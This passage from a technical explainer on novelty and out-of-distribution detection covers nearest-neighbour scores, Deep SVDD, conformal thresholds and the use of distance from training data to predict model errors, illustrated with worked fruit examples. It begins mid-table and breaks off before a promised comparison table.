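| Input | Activations | Score before dividing | Activations after dividing | Score after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | (24, 32) | 21.5 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.28 |
| Novel image | (5, 0) | 16.3 | (1, 0) | 0.89 |

Before the division, the familiar image looks more novel because its large activations put it far from everything else. Sun and colleagues found that familiar images also tended to have longer activation vectors in a real network. On ImageNet, dividing each vector by its length cut the miss rate by about 61 percentage points.

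They explain the score as an estimate of density. If the ball reaching to the k-th neighbour has volume V, the density there is roughly k/(nV), where n is the number of training points, so a longer distance to that neighbour means a lower density. Their proof that thresholding this estimate is a good rule assumes that novel inputs are equally likely anywhere outside the dense regions of familiar data. This is much the same convenient assumption that justified choosing the smallest volume.

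With an ordinary ImageNet classifier and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the method missed 54.7% of novel images, compared with 87.4% for the Mahalanobis distance. A score based on the classifier's outputs missed 58.4%, so the method had only a small advantage over detectors that use no distances. When Sun and colleagues used contrastive training, which brings activations of the same class closer together, the method's miss rate fell to 38.5%, compared with 63.2% for the Mahalanobis distance on the same network.

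Storing and searching a small sample of the training points is often enough. With 1% of ImageNet, or about ten images per class, and k reduced from 1,000 to 10, the miss rate rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%. The total time per image fell from 10.5 to 7.0 milliseconds.

### Training a network to fill a small ball

Kernel methods bend the boundary around fixed measurements. Deep SVDD instead trains a network to produce measurements for which a plain ball works well. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, fix a centre c and train the network's weights W to minimise

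(1/n) Σ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ‖Wˡ‖²,

where φ(x; W) is the network's output and the second term penalises large weights in each layer l. The novelty score of an input is the squared distance of its output from c. The hope is that the network can bring the training data together only by learning what they have in common, so that novel inputs end up farther away. A second version also learns a radius and leaves some training points outside, as SVDD does.

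The method fails if the network maps every input to the centre, which Ruff and colleagues call hypersphere collapse. For example, a network for the fruits might have a single output, w₁ × width + w₂ × height + b, with the centre at c = 1. If w₁ = w₂ = 0 and b = 1, the output is 1 for every input. The distance term is then 0, its best possible value, but every input scores 0, including the cucumber, so the detector can't identify novel inputs.

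Ruff and colleagues prove that three design choices allow collapse, and they avoid each one:

- If training can move the centre, it can set all the weights to 0 and move the centre to the resulting output. They fix c in advance, at the average output of the starting network, whose weights come from a network that they had already trained to compress and rebuild the training images.
- A constant term such as b lets the network ignore its input. They remove all such terms.
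- An activation function with a nonzero upper or lower limit can get stuck near that limit and act as a constant. They use unbounded functions, or ones whose only limit is 0.

Removing b prevents collapse but doesn't make the fruit network a good detector. If the penalty on large weights is negligible, the best weights are w₁ = w₂ ≈ 0.158, so the output depends only on width plus height. The pear at (1, 3) has the highest score of the training fruits, 0.136. The pineapple scores 2.33, so a threshold just above 0.136 flags it. But the cucumber's width and height add up to 7, the same as for two of the training pears, so it scores only 0.011. The network learned to measure overall size because the training fruits vary less in size than in shape, so it can't detect the cucumber's unusual shape.

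Chong, Ruff and colleagues returned to the problem of collapse two years later in *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020).

The original experiments treated one class at a time as familiar and the other nine as novel. Averaged over the ten handwritten digits, Deep SVDD had an AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.913 for kernel SVDD. On CIFAR-10 photographs, both averaged 0.648. The kernel method had a small advantage in these tests because Ruff and colleagues chose its width using a tenth of the labelled test data. Deep SVDD was little better than guessing on some classes, such as birds (0.508). It did better than kernel SVDD on stop signs that an attacker had altered (0.803 compared with 0.675), although the test included only 20 altered signs.

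### How the methods compare

Sun and colleagues compared nearest neighbours with a one-class support vector machine on the same CIFAR-10 activations from a contrastively trained network. The average AUROC was 0.979 for nearest neighbours and 0.652 for the support vector machine, though the support vector machine's result may depend heavily on its settings.

Recent benchmarks mostly leave out these older methods and compare detectors that use the activations of a trained classifier. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) introduces one of the newest, which measures how much adding an input to a class's training data would increase the diversity of that class. For activation vectors of length 1, the diversity of a class is 1 divided by the average squared inner product over all ordered pairs of examples, including each example paired with itself.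 A class of three identical vectors has a diversity of 1, and adding a fourth identical vector leaves it at 1. If the fourth vector is instead at right angles to the others, 10 of the 16 pairs have a squared inner product of 1 and 6 have 0, so the diversity rises to 16/10 = 1.6. The new vector's novelty for the class is log 1.6 ≈ 0.47.

To save time, the method summarises each class by its main direction. An input's novelty for a class depends only on the angle between its activations and that direction, so a threshold on this part of the score accepts inputs whose activations lie within a cone around the direction. The full score adds the novelty for the most probable classes, with weights based on the classifier's probabilities. In some settings it also subtracts a score for the data set as a whole.

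Pasarkar and Dieng compared it with 11 other detectors on standard tests. The average AUROCs for some of them were:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's highest class probability | 0.898 | 0.786 | 0.817 |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 0.922 | 0.817 | 0.791 |
| Kernel principal components | 0.923 | 0.805 | 0.690 |
| Mahalanobis distance, normalised and relative | 0.914 | 0.816 | 0.868 |
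| Vendi Novelty Score | 0.931 | 0.823 | 0.885 |

The Mahalanobis detector in this table divides activations by their length, as Müller and Hein recommend, and compares the distance from each class with the distance from the whole data set. It beats nearest neighbours on ImageNet, whereas Sun and colleagues found that nearest neighbours beat older versions of the Mahalanobis detector. The two studies used different networks and different novel images, so the cause isn't certain, but these two corrections probably matter at least as much as the choice between ellipsoids and neighbours.

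The averages combine very different results for different kinds of novelty. On ImageNet, nearest neighbours detected pictures of textures better than any other method, with an AUROC of 0.937. On SSB-Hard, a set of novel objects chosen to be difficult, they reached only 0.575.

Much of the Vendi score's lead on ImageNet seems to come from the classifier's probabilities, which the plain Mahalanobis distance doesn't use. When Pasarkar and Dieng weighted the Mahalanobis distances by the same probabilities, the average AUROC over the three ImageNet networks rose from 0.868 to 0.883, compared with 0.885 for the Vendi score. The weighted distance did slightly better than the Vendi score on one of the three networks. On CIFAR-10, the weights didn't help, and the Vendi score still led by about two points.

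The Vendi score has a clearer advantage in speed. It took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds per image on the ImageNet networks, including the time to run the classifier, while the Mahalanobis detector took 14 to 65. Like nearest neighbours, it worked about as well with 1% of the training data as with all of it. Its main practical weakness is that the builder has to set three numbers. Pasarkar and Dieng chose them using images of random noise, which they admit may not resemble the novel inputs a system receives in use.

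### Choosing a method

For a few hundred or a few thousand points with a handful of measurements each, SVDD with a Gaussian kernel is a reasonable choice because it can follow a curved boundary and trains quickly at that size. With only a few dozen points, any kernel width small enough to bend the boundary may turn most of the points into support vectors. A plain ball or ellipsoid is then safer, since so few points can't establish a more detailed shape.

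Kernel methods become impractical for large data sets because the computation needed for training grows at least with the square of the number of points. For 60,000 images, the table of kernel values has 3.6 billion entries. Nearest-neighbour methods that use a random sample avoid this problem, as do methods that store only a summary of each class.

Nearest neighbours and narrow kernels suit clustered data because both can leave the gaps between clusters outside the boundary. The number of neighbours, k, should be smaller than the number of training points in the smallest cluster the builder wants to accept. If a cluster has 20 training points and k is 50, the k-th neighbour of every point in it belongs to another cluster, and the detector may flag the whole cluster. Clusters of very different density are harder to fit because one kernel width or radius has to work for all of them. Fitting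 a separate boundary to each cluster helps if the builder knows where the clusters are.

For high-dimensional inputs such as photographs, a trained classifier's activations are usually a better starting point than the pixels. The normalised Mahalanobis distance and the Vendi score have the best recent results there, and nearest neighbours are a useful alternative when the classes have irregular shapes. Deep SVDD is mainly useful when there is only one familiar class and no suitable network to take activations from. Anyone using it should check that a few obviously strange inputs score higher than the training data, because a collapsed network gives every input the same score.

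## Setting the threshold

Each of these methods gives an input a novelty score, and the builder must decide how high a score to accept. Builders usually have only familiar data, so they typically choose a threshold that gives a fixed false-alarm rate and accept whatever miss rate results.

### The quantile rule

The simplest rule is to choose the share α of familiar inputs to leave outside and set the threshold τ so that this share of their scores exceeds it. With 1,000 scores and α = 5%, τ is the 950th smallest, which leaves 50 above it.

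The threshold τ comes out too low if the scores come from the points used to fit the volume. Nearest-neighbour detection is the extreme case, because every training point is at distance 0 from itself. All 1,000 scores and τ are therefore 0, and the detector flags every new input that isn't an exact copy of a training point. Other detectors have a milder version of the problem, because fitting adapts the boundary to the training points but not to new ones. Meeds, in *Novelty Detection Model Selection Using Volume Estimation*, describes an overfitted volume that leaves out the chosen share of the training data but a much larger share of new familiar inputs.

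The builder therefore needs scores from familiar inputs that were not used to fit the detector. One way to get them is cross-validation, which splits the data into, say, ten parts, fits the detector on nine, scores the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been scored. The other is to hold out one calibration set from the fitting.

### What ν controls

In a one-class support vector machine, as in SVDD, ν is an upper bound on the fraction of the n training points that lie outside the boundary and a lower bound on the fraction that are support vectors. Both bounds come from capping each point's weight at 1/(νn). Because the weights must add up to 1, at least νn points need weights above 0, and these points are the support vectors. With 1,000 points and ν = 0.05, at most 50 are outside and at least 50 are support vectors.

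In the SVDD example with the mismeasured pear, n = 6 and C = 0.3, so ν = 1/(nC) ≈ 0.56. Two of the six fruits (33%) were outside the circle, and four (67%) were support vectors.

Schölkopf and colleagues prove that both fractions approach ν as the training set grows, if no single input has a positive probability and the kernel is smooth, such as the Gaussian. With a finite training set, ν doesn't limit the false-alarm rate on new inputs. They advise loosening the boundary for new inputs by accepting any whose weighted sum reaches ηρ instead of ρ, with η below 1, but they don't recommend a value for η.

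The share of training points that become support vectors is often a better guide to the false alarm rate than the share that fall outside the boundary. In *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, Tax and Duin (2001) trained SVDD on 400 handwritten threes, and 11% of them became support vectors. The detector rejected 24 of 200 new threes, or 12%.

### Conformal calibration

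Conformal calibration turns any novelty score into a p-value and guarantees a limit on the false-alarm rate. In the version that Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study, the builder fits the detector on one part of the familiar data and scores the rest, which form a calibration set of n inputs. The p-value of a new input x is

p(x) = (1 + the number of calibration scores at least as large as S(x)) / (n + 1),

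and the detector flags x if p(x) ≤ α. With 99 calibration fruits and α = 5%, four new objects might give these results:

| New object | Calibration scores at least as large | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pear | 40 | 0.41 | Accepted |
| Wide apple | 7 | 0.08 | Accepted |
| Misshapen pear | 3 | 0.04 | Flagged |
| Cucumber | 0 | 0.01 | Flagged |

The detector flags an object when at most four calibration scores are as large as its own, so the threshold is the fifth-largest calibration score. This is the quantile rule with a small correction that counts the new object as part of the calibration set.

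The false-alarm rate is at most 5%. Suppose the new object is familiar and no two scores are equal. The 100 scores then come from the same source, and none of the 100 objects influenced the fitting, so the new object is equally likely to have any rank from first to hundredth. Its p-value is 0.05 or less only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5/100. Ties can only raise its p-value, so they can't increase the false-alarm rate. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) gives the general result that the rate is at most α and, without ties, at least α − 1/(n + 1).

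The argument assumes nothing about the shape of the data or the quality of the detector, so it holds equally for a box and a deep network. It does require setting some data aside for calibration. *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) notes that a smaller calibration set gives coarser p-values, and that splitting the data at random makes the results depend on the split. With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). For 19 inputs that is 0.05, so a detector set to a false-alarm rate of 1% would never flag anything, and it would need at least 99 inputs to do so.

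### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee doesn't cover misses. A detector that ignores the input and outputs a random number satisfies it, flagging about 5% of familiar inputs and about 5% of novel ones.

The false-alarm guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets, and a builder usually has just one. With 99 calibration inputs and α = 5%, the actual false-alarm rate is above 5% for about 44% of possible calibration sets and above 8% for about 9% of them. With 999 inputs, the rate varies much less and is above 6% for about 8% of sets. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that are valid at every threshold at once for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. The adjustment makes the detector flag inputs less readily, so it can miss more novel ones.

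Sharing one calibration set also causes trouble for tests that combine the p-values of a whole batch to check whether it contains anything novel. Fisher's test, a standard way to combine p-values, assumes that they are independent, but an unlucky calibration set shifts them all together. Bates and colleagues calculate that when the batch and the calibration set are both large and the batch is three times the size of the calibration set, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 20.5%.

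If the source of the data changes, new inputs are no longer interchangeable with the calibration inputs and the proof no longer applies. Suppose familiar scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. If a wet summer makes the whole crop larger and raises the average score by one standard deviation, the rate rises to 26%.

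Even without any change, the 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all familiar inputs. If 90% of the crop is a common variety with a false-alarm rate of 2%, and 10% is a rare variety with a rate of 32%, the overall rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%. A builder who can identify the varieties can calibrate a separate threshold for each if each has enough calibration examples. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) uses localised p-values to address the related problem of conditional novelties, which are inputs that are unusual given something else known about them. For example, a height of 5 units is ordinary for a pear but unusual for an apple.

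### Why most alarms can be false

A low false-alarm rate doesn't mean that few of the alarms are false. Suppose a detector receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are novel. It catches 90% of the novel inputs and flags 5% of the familiar ones:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

If 1% of 10,000 inputs are novel, a detector that flags 90% of novel inputs and 5% of familiar ones raises 585 alarms, of which only 90, or about 15%, are real. The other 495 are false alarms, because familiar inputs are so much more common. If 10% of the inputs were novel, the same detector would raise 900 real alarms and 450 false ones, so 67% would be real. Its AUROC would be the same in both cases.

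If 1% of inputs are novel, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% (90/9,900) for half of the alarms to be real, with the detector still catching 90% of novel inputs. Raising the threshold usually reduces detections too, so meeting this target requires a better novelty score. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the effort of reviewing an alarm compares with the harm from a missed error.

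When inputs arrive in batches, the builder can set a limit q on the expected share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of the m inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that with conformal p-values this procedure keeps the expected share of false alarms at or below q, on average over calibration sets.

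The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure requires a lot of calibration data. In a batch of 10,000 inputs with a target false discovery rate of 10%, it can flag 100 inputs only if all of their p-values are at most 100 × 0.1/10,000 = 0.001. P-values that small require at least 999 calibration inputs, even if all 100 flagged inputs outscore the whole calibration set.

### Choosing settings without novel examples

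Fixing the false-alarm rate usually doesn't determine a detector's other settings. In SVDD, many combinations of the kernel width s and ν can give a rate of 5%, and some produce much looser boundaries than others. To choose among them, the builder needs some estimate of the miss rate.

Tax and Duin estimate it with artificial outliers. They generate points spread evenly over a ball around the training data and count how many the detector accepts. They then choose the settings that minimise

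Λ = λ × (share of training points that are support vectors) + (1 − λ) × (share of artificial outliers accepted),

where the first share estimates the false-alarm rate and λ is usually 1/2. For example, a setting with 10% support vectors that accepts 4% of the artificial outliers has Λ = 0.07, which beats one with 6% and 14%, where Λ = 0.10.

To place a point in a ball of radius R, they draw each coordinate from a bell curve, which gives a random direction. They then change the point's distance from the centre. For the points to be evenly spread, that distance must be R × u^(1/m), where m is the number of dimensions and u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In ten dimensions, half the points then lie more than 93% of the way from the centre to the surface.

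A box would be easier to sample from, but in many dimensions most of it lies far from the data. Tax and Duin tested the consequences on an image containing two textures. They trained SVDD on 400 small patches of one texture, used 100,000 artificial outliers to choose the settings, and then tested it on real patches of both:

| Features kept | Artificial outliers drawn from | Artificial outliers accepted | Familiar patches rejected | Real novel patches accepted |
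|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | Ball | 0.0% | 4.9% | 41.9% |
| 35 | Ball | 1.4% | 3.0% | 40.0% |
| 12 | Ball | 5.0% | 6.5% | 15.6% |
| 12 | Box | 0.0% | 1.6% | 50.7% |

With 160 features, almost no artificial outliers fell inside any boundary that the search tried, so tightening the boundary didn't improve Λ and the search ended with a loose one. The box had the same effect with only 12 features. With 35 features, one manually chosen setting did better, rejecting 8.4% of familiar patches and accepting 12.6% of novel ones. Tax and Duin suggest that their method is feasible up to about 30 dimensions.

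Meeds has the user set a target false-alarm rate and keeps only detectors whose cross-validated rate is within 15% of that target, so a target of 5% allows 4.25% to 5.75%. From these, the method selects the detector whose accepted region has the smallest volume. It measures volume in the original input space so that different kinds of detectors can be compared fairly.

Counting random points is a poor way to measure volume in many dimensions. One of Meeds's test shapes was a ten-dimensional ellipsoid with a radius of 10 in one direction and 1 in the others. The smallest ball around it has a billion times its volume, and counting points from that ball gave an estimate of 0 in all ten runs. Meeds starts with a ball that fits inside the region and enlarges it in steps that double its volume. At each step, Meeds samples points to estimate how much the part of the region inside the ball has grown.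 This ratio is between 1 and 2, so it is easy to estimate. Multiplying the first ball's volume by all these ratios gives the volume of the region. For the ellipsoid, the estimates were off by about 6% on average.

Meeds compared the two ways of measuring volume on six data sets at five false-alarm rates, using four kinds of detector. Measuring with nested balls selected the detector with the fewest misses in 25 of the 30 cases, and simple counting did so in 13. Even the best available detector can perform poorly. On a set of yeast proteins, the selected detector missed 98% of novel examples at a target false-alarm rate of 1%, and 71% at 5%.

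Both methods assume that novel inputs are spread evenly over a bounded region, which can be badly wrong. In another of Tax and Duin's images, the familiar texture was straws and the novel texture was shorter pieces of the same straws. The detector accepted 9.9% of the artificial outliers but 98.9% of the real novel patches. The real patches formed a tight cluster inside the familiar data, so generating more artificial outliers would not have revealed the problem.

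"Evenly" also depends on how the builder records a measurement. Suppose two detectors have the same false-alarm rate, but one accepts widths from 1 to 2 and the other accepts widths from 4 to 5.5. The first region is smaller, with a length of 1 compared with 1.5. If the builder records the natural logarithm of the width instead, the lengths are 0.69 and 0.32, and the second region is smaller.

### Contaminated and extreme training points

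So far, all the calibration data have been familiar. Suppose instead that 20 of 999 calibration objects are foreign and score higher than every real fruit. With α = 5%, the threshold is the 50th-largest score, which is now only the 30th-largest among the 979 real fruits. The chance that a new fruit exceeds it is 30/980 ≈ 3.1%. Such contamination raises the threshold, so the detector gives fewer false alarms but also misses more novel objects. Bashari and colleagues found the same pattern on nine real data sets. The false-alarm rate can rise if the foreign objects have unusually low scores, but the researchers consider this less common in practice.

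Deleting the highest scores can overcorrect. If the builder removes the top 50 objects without checking them, 30 real fruits are lost along with the 20 foreign objects, and the false-alarm rate rises to about 7.9%. Bashari and colleagues recommend having a person inspect the highest-scoring calibration examples and remove only confirmed outliers. Here, checking the top 50 and removing only the foreign objects would restore the rate to 5%.

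Inspecting high scores can also reveal bad labels. Schölkopf and colleagues fitted a one-class support vector machine (ν = 0.05) to 2,007 handwritten digits. They included each digit's label in the input so that a wrong label would look unusual. Most of the 20 digits it ranked as most unusual were oddly written or mislabelled.

Contamination does more damage when it reaches the fitting data, because it moves the boundary, as the mismeasured pear did. But correct training examples can stretch a volume too. In *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that some of an ImageNet classifier's activations on its training data lay far from the average. On average, these extreme activations were closer to those of novel images that resembled the training data than to those of familiar images.

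To fix this, they clip each activation of a training image to within a set distance of its average, using a percentile of the training distances as the limit. Suppose one activation has an average of 2 and a limit of 1.5. Clipping changes a training image's value of 6 to 3.5. On this activation, the training image's distance from a novel image with a value of 5.8 grows from 0.2 to 2.3, and its distance from a familiar image with a value of 3 shrinks from 3 to 0.5. If 6 had been the upper bound of a box, clipping would also have lowered that bound to 3.5, leaving the novel image outside.

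Without clipping, the nearest-neighbour detector missed 30.4% of the images in iNaturalist at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Liu and colleagues treat iNaturalist as the data set most similar to ImageNet. Clipping reduced the miss rate by 5.65 percentage points. On textures, which differ more from ImageNet, the detectors they tested did as well with clipping as without it, or slightly better. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance gained much less than the others.

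These experiments tested distance scores, so they are only indirect evidence about fitted volumes. They do show that a few extreme training values can make novel inputs look familiar even when nothing is wrong with the data. Detection got worse when Liu and colleagues clipped too much or too little, so the builder needs to choose the percentile with some care. Clipping also moves the training data away from rare but genuine familiar inputs, which may then account for more of the false alarms. Because clipping changes the scores, the builder has to clip the training data before calibrating the threshold.

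## Testing whether distance predicts error

A threshold chosen from familiar data limits how often a detector flags familiar inputs, but the builder still doesn't know whether the model's answers are worse for flagged inputs. To find out, the builder has to compare the model's errors with the novelty scores on cases with known answers.

### A test for one's own model

The test has six steps:

1. Train the model and fit the detector, then leave both unchanged.
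2. Collect labelled cases that neither has used. Some should come from the source of the training data, and some from a source the model might plausibly meet next, such as another orchard or a later harvest.
3. Record each case's distance from the training data and whether the model's answer is right.
4. Sort the cases by distance, divide them into groups of equal size, and plot the error rate in each group.
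5. Reject the farthest cases a few at a time, and plot the error rate on the remaining cases against the share that remain.
6. Repeat step 5 with a simpler signal, usually the model's confidence, and compare the two curves.

A classifier's confidence is normally the highest probability it gives to any class. When a model abstains on some cases, its coverage is the share it still answers, and its selective risk is its error rate on those answered cases.

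Suppose a model makes 100 errors on 1,000 labelled cases, and the builder divides the cases into four groups by distance:

| Distance from the training data | Cases | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 250 | 5 | 2% |
| Fairly near | 250 | 10 | 4% |
| Fairly far | 250 | 20 | 8% |
| Farthest | 250 | 65 | 26% |

Errors become more common with distance, as the closeness assumption implies, although the model still gets 74% of the farthest cases right. Rejecting the farthest group leaves 35 errors in 750 cases and lowers the error rate from 10% to 4.7%.

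Now suppose the builder rejects the 250 least confident cases instead, and only 15 errors remain. The error rate falls to 2%. If five of those 15 errors are among the 500 most confident cases and one is among the 250 most confident, the two risk–coverage curves pass through these points:

| Coverage | Selective risk, rejecting the farthest first | Selective risk, rejecting the least confident first |
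|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 75% | 4.7% | 2% |
| 50% | 3% | 1% |
| 25% | 2% | 0.4% |

Rejecting cases at random would leave the risk at about 10% throughout, so distance is useful here. But confidence is more useful at every coverage below 100%, and the model provides it without extra computation. A builder who stopped after step 4 would not learn that confidence works better.

With only 250 cases in each group, the 26% error rate has a margin of error of about five percentage points, and the increase from 5 errors to 10 could easily be due to chance.

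Mixing two sources can also create a trend that exists in neither. Suppose the model gets 4% of familiar cases and 24% of shifted cases wrong, whatever their distance. If the near group has 200 familiar and 50 shifted cases, it contains 8 + 12 = 20 errors, or 8%. If the far group has 50 familiar and 200 shifted cases, it contains 2 + 48 = 50 errors, or 20%. Distance predicts error here only because it helps to tell the two sources apart. The builder should therefore also plot error against distance for each source separately.

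### From molecules to maps

Chemists call the region where a predictive model may be trusted its applicability domain. They often use models to predict the properties of molecules unlike any they have tested, so they have long had to ask where a model becomes unreliable. In *Predicting into unknown space?*, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) adapted the idea to ecological maps, citing a 2004 study by Sheridan and colleagues as an example of measuring the distance between new cases and training data.

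Makers of ecological maps train a model on field samples and then apply it everywhere, including places nobody has sampled. One global map of soil nematodes, for example, covers central Africa and north-east Asia with no training data from either. Meyer and Pebesma wanted to mark the area where the error measured in cross-validation still applies.

Their dissimilarity index is the distance from a new place to the nearest training point, divided by the average distance between training points. Distances are calculated after standardising each measurement and multiplying it by its importance in the model. For the six fruits, with both measurements equally important, the average distance is 2.68. The ordinary pear at (3.5, 4) is 0.5 from its nearest training fruit and has an index of 0.19, while the cucumber is 2.83 away and has an index of 1.05.

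To set the threshold, they calculated the index for each training point, measuring distance only to points in other cross-validation folds. They tested the method on 972 simulated mapping tasks. For each task, they generated an outcome for all of Europe from climate data, trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) on 25 to 100 sampled places, and compared its predictions with the true values everywhere.

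Meyer and Pebesma chose a threshold at the 95th percentile because it best matched the typical error inside the resulting area to the cross-validation error, with an average difference of only 0.002. That match is therefore not independent evidence. The errors outside the area are more informative, and they were considerably larger than cross-validation had suggested.

One of the simulations, examined in detail, had an outcome between 0 and 1 and 50 sampled places. The root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large errors, was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside. The correlation between the index and the size of the error was 0.71, or 0.62 without the importance weights.

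The spread of the trees' predictions, the usual measure of a random forest's uncertainty, had a very different pattern from the true errors. Beyond the edge of the data, the trees can keep making the same predictions as at the edge, so the spread stays the same while the true values move away from those predictions. In this case, distance contained information about error that the spread lacked.

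The simulations were a favourable test of distance as a predictor of error, however, because the outcome was an exact function of the climate data. A lack of similar training points was therefore almost the only source of error. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker relationship between distance and error where the measurements explain the outcome poorly. They also note that taking the logarithm of a measurement would leave a random forest's predictions unchanged but could greatly change the area of applicability by changing the distances.

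How the builder splits the data also matters. In another test, the training data formed 50 tight clusters of ten points. Random cross-validation gave an error of 0.021, because nearly every point left out had close neighbours in the training set. Leaving out whole clusters gave 0.039. The random split produced a small area with a true error of 0.024, and the cluster split produced a larger area with a true error of 0.043. Both areas were reasonable, but reporting the larger area with the random cross-validation error would have made the map look about twice as accurate as it was.

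A single isolated training point can also make a place look familiar. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes software that now also counts how many training points lie within the threshold distance of each place.

### Materials and the density of training data

Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, used density for a similar reason, and also to avoid the empty regions inside a convex hull. They place a small bump, or kernel, on each training point and add the bumps together to estimate the density. The dissimilarity of a new input x is then

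d(x) = 1 − density at x / highest density at any training point.

The score d is 0 where the training data are densest. Each bump has a limited width, so d is exactly 1 for any input beyond the reach of all of them. An input just outside the data therefore gets the same score as one extremely far away.

They tested this on four sets of materials data and one synthetic set, using four kinds of model on each. They included test data that differed more and more from the training data. A prediction counted as bad if its error was at least as large as the average error from always guessing the mean. They measured how well d separated bad predictions from good ones, first one prediction at a time and then in groups with similar values of d. They also tested whether d could separate chemically unrelated materials, which tests novelty alone.

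They measured success with the area under the precision–recall curve. Here, precision is the share of accepted cases that are good, and recall is the share of good cases that the detector accepts. A perfect score is 1, while guessing scores the share of cases that are good, which was between 0.43 and 0.64 for single predictions in the three data sets below. The ranges cover the different models or, for superconductors in the first column, the different families of material:

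| Data set | Unrelated materials | Single predictions | Groups of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 0.68 | 0.90 to 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Steel strength | 0.99 | 0.62 to 0.83 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Superconductors | 0.84 to 0.97 | 0.61 to 0.79 | 0.78 to 1.00 |

For steel, the score was almost perfect at recognising unrelated materials but much worse at finding individual bad predictions. For diffusion, the opposite was true. How well the score detected novelty was therefore a poor guide to how well it detected errors, even on the same data.

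Distance worked much better for groups of predictions than for single predictions. In 16 of the 20 combinations of data and model, a threshold on d separated the good groups from the bad ones perfectly. This is partly because a model that is unreliable in some region can still get a particular case right by luck, and averaging removes that luck. In the worked example, the farthest group is easy to identify as the worst, but 185 of its 250 answers are right. Schultz and colleagues also used d to form the groups, which they admit could slightly favour the method.

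The results for single predictions are weaker than they appear. Schultz and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise F1, an average of precision and recall that is high only when both are high. In seven of the 20 combinations, the chosen threshold accepted practically every case. Accepting everything can still produce a high F1. If 74% of cases are good, it gives a precision of 0.74, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.85. A builder who wants a useful alarm should instead set a minimum precision, which their method also permits.

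*Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) already applies this approach to models of 33 materials properties. Each new prediction comes with a label that indicates whether the input is within the model's domain.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

After deployment, a builder often has many new inputs but no correct answers for them. Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) found in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* that distance can help estimate an image classifier's accuracy in this situation.

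Roschewitz and Glocker started with an existing method that uses only confidence. It sets a confidence threshold on familiar labelled images so that the share below the threshold equals the model's error rate. On new images, it counts answers above the threshold as right and the rest as wrong. Roschewitz and Glocker added a distance check, which counts an answer as wrong if the image's average distance to its 25 nearest training images is above the 99th percentile for familiar images. In their best version, each class has its own distance threshold.

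Suppose 900 of 1,000 new images are above the confidence threshold, so the original method estimates an accuracy of 90%. If 120 of those 900 fail the distance check, the new estimate is 78%. If the true accuracy is 80%, the check reduces the estimation error from 10 percentage points to 2.

The tests covered 13 tasks, with between 18 and 259 models for each. The distance check reduced the typical estimation error by a median of 30%. Two tasks used medical images of tissue. On one, where the training and test images came from different sites, the average estimation error fell from 2.67 to 1.14 percentage points. On the other, where laboratories stained the tissue differently, it fell from 6.86 to 4.71. In an example from this second tissue task, one region of the feature space contained many new images but few familiar ones, and the model got most of the images there wrong.

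Nearest-neighbour distance worked better overall than Mahalanobis distance. But for animals photographed by automatic cameras, the check raised the estimation error from 7.15 to 9.13 points. The distance threshold was poor because some species were missing from the familiar images used to set it. The check can also underestimate accuracy when the shift is very large, because it counts every distant answer as wrong. For models trained on photographs and tested on paintings, cartoons and sketches, the average estimation error was still 26 points, compared with about 13 for a method based only on confidence.

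These results support the closeness assumption on average, but they don't show that distance identifies individual errors. If the model is right on 50 distant images and wrong on 50 accepted ones, the mistakes cancel and the accuracy estimate is exact, even though the method has misjudged 100 images.

### Catching novelty and catching mistakes

Researchers who build novelty detectors for classifiers often say they want to catch the classifier's errors, but then test only whether the detector recognises a different data set. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) instead compared how well many scores detect errors on familiar images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes, and entirely new classes.

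Their main measure was the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, which is the area under the risk–coverage curve. They preferred it to AUROC because some methods for catching errors also change the classifier. In the worked example, averaging the four rows gives 4.9% for distance and 3.4% for confidence.

Suppose one classifier makes 50 errors and its detector catches 40, while another makes 12 and its detector catches 4. The first detector catches 80% of the errors but misses 10, and the second catches only 33% but misses 8. AUROC measures only how well a score ranks a classifier's errors above its correct answers, so it doesn't account for the errors that a better classifier avoids. Average selective risk reflects both the ranking and the classifier's accuracy.

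No method they tested did better than the classifier's highest class probability across the whole range of tests. The table compares this confidence score with the Mahalanobis distance, using the same kind of network, a vision transformer that had already learned from ImageNet:

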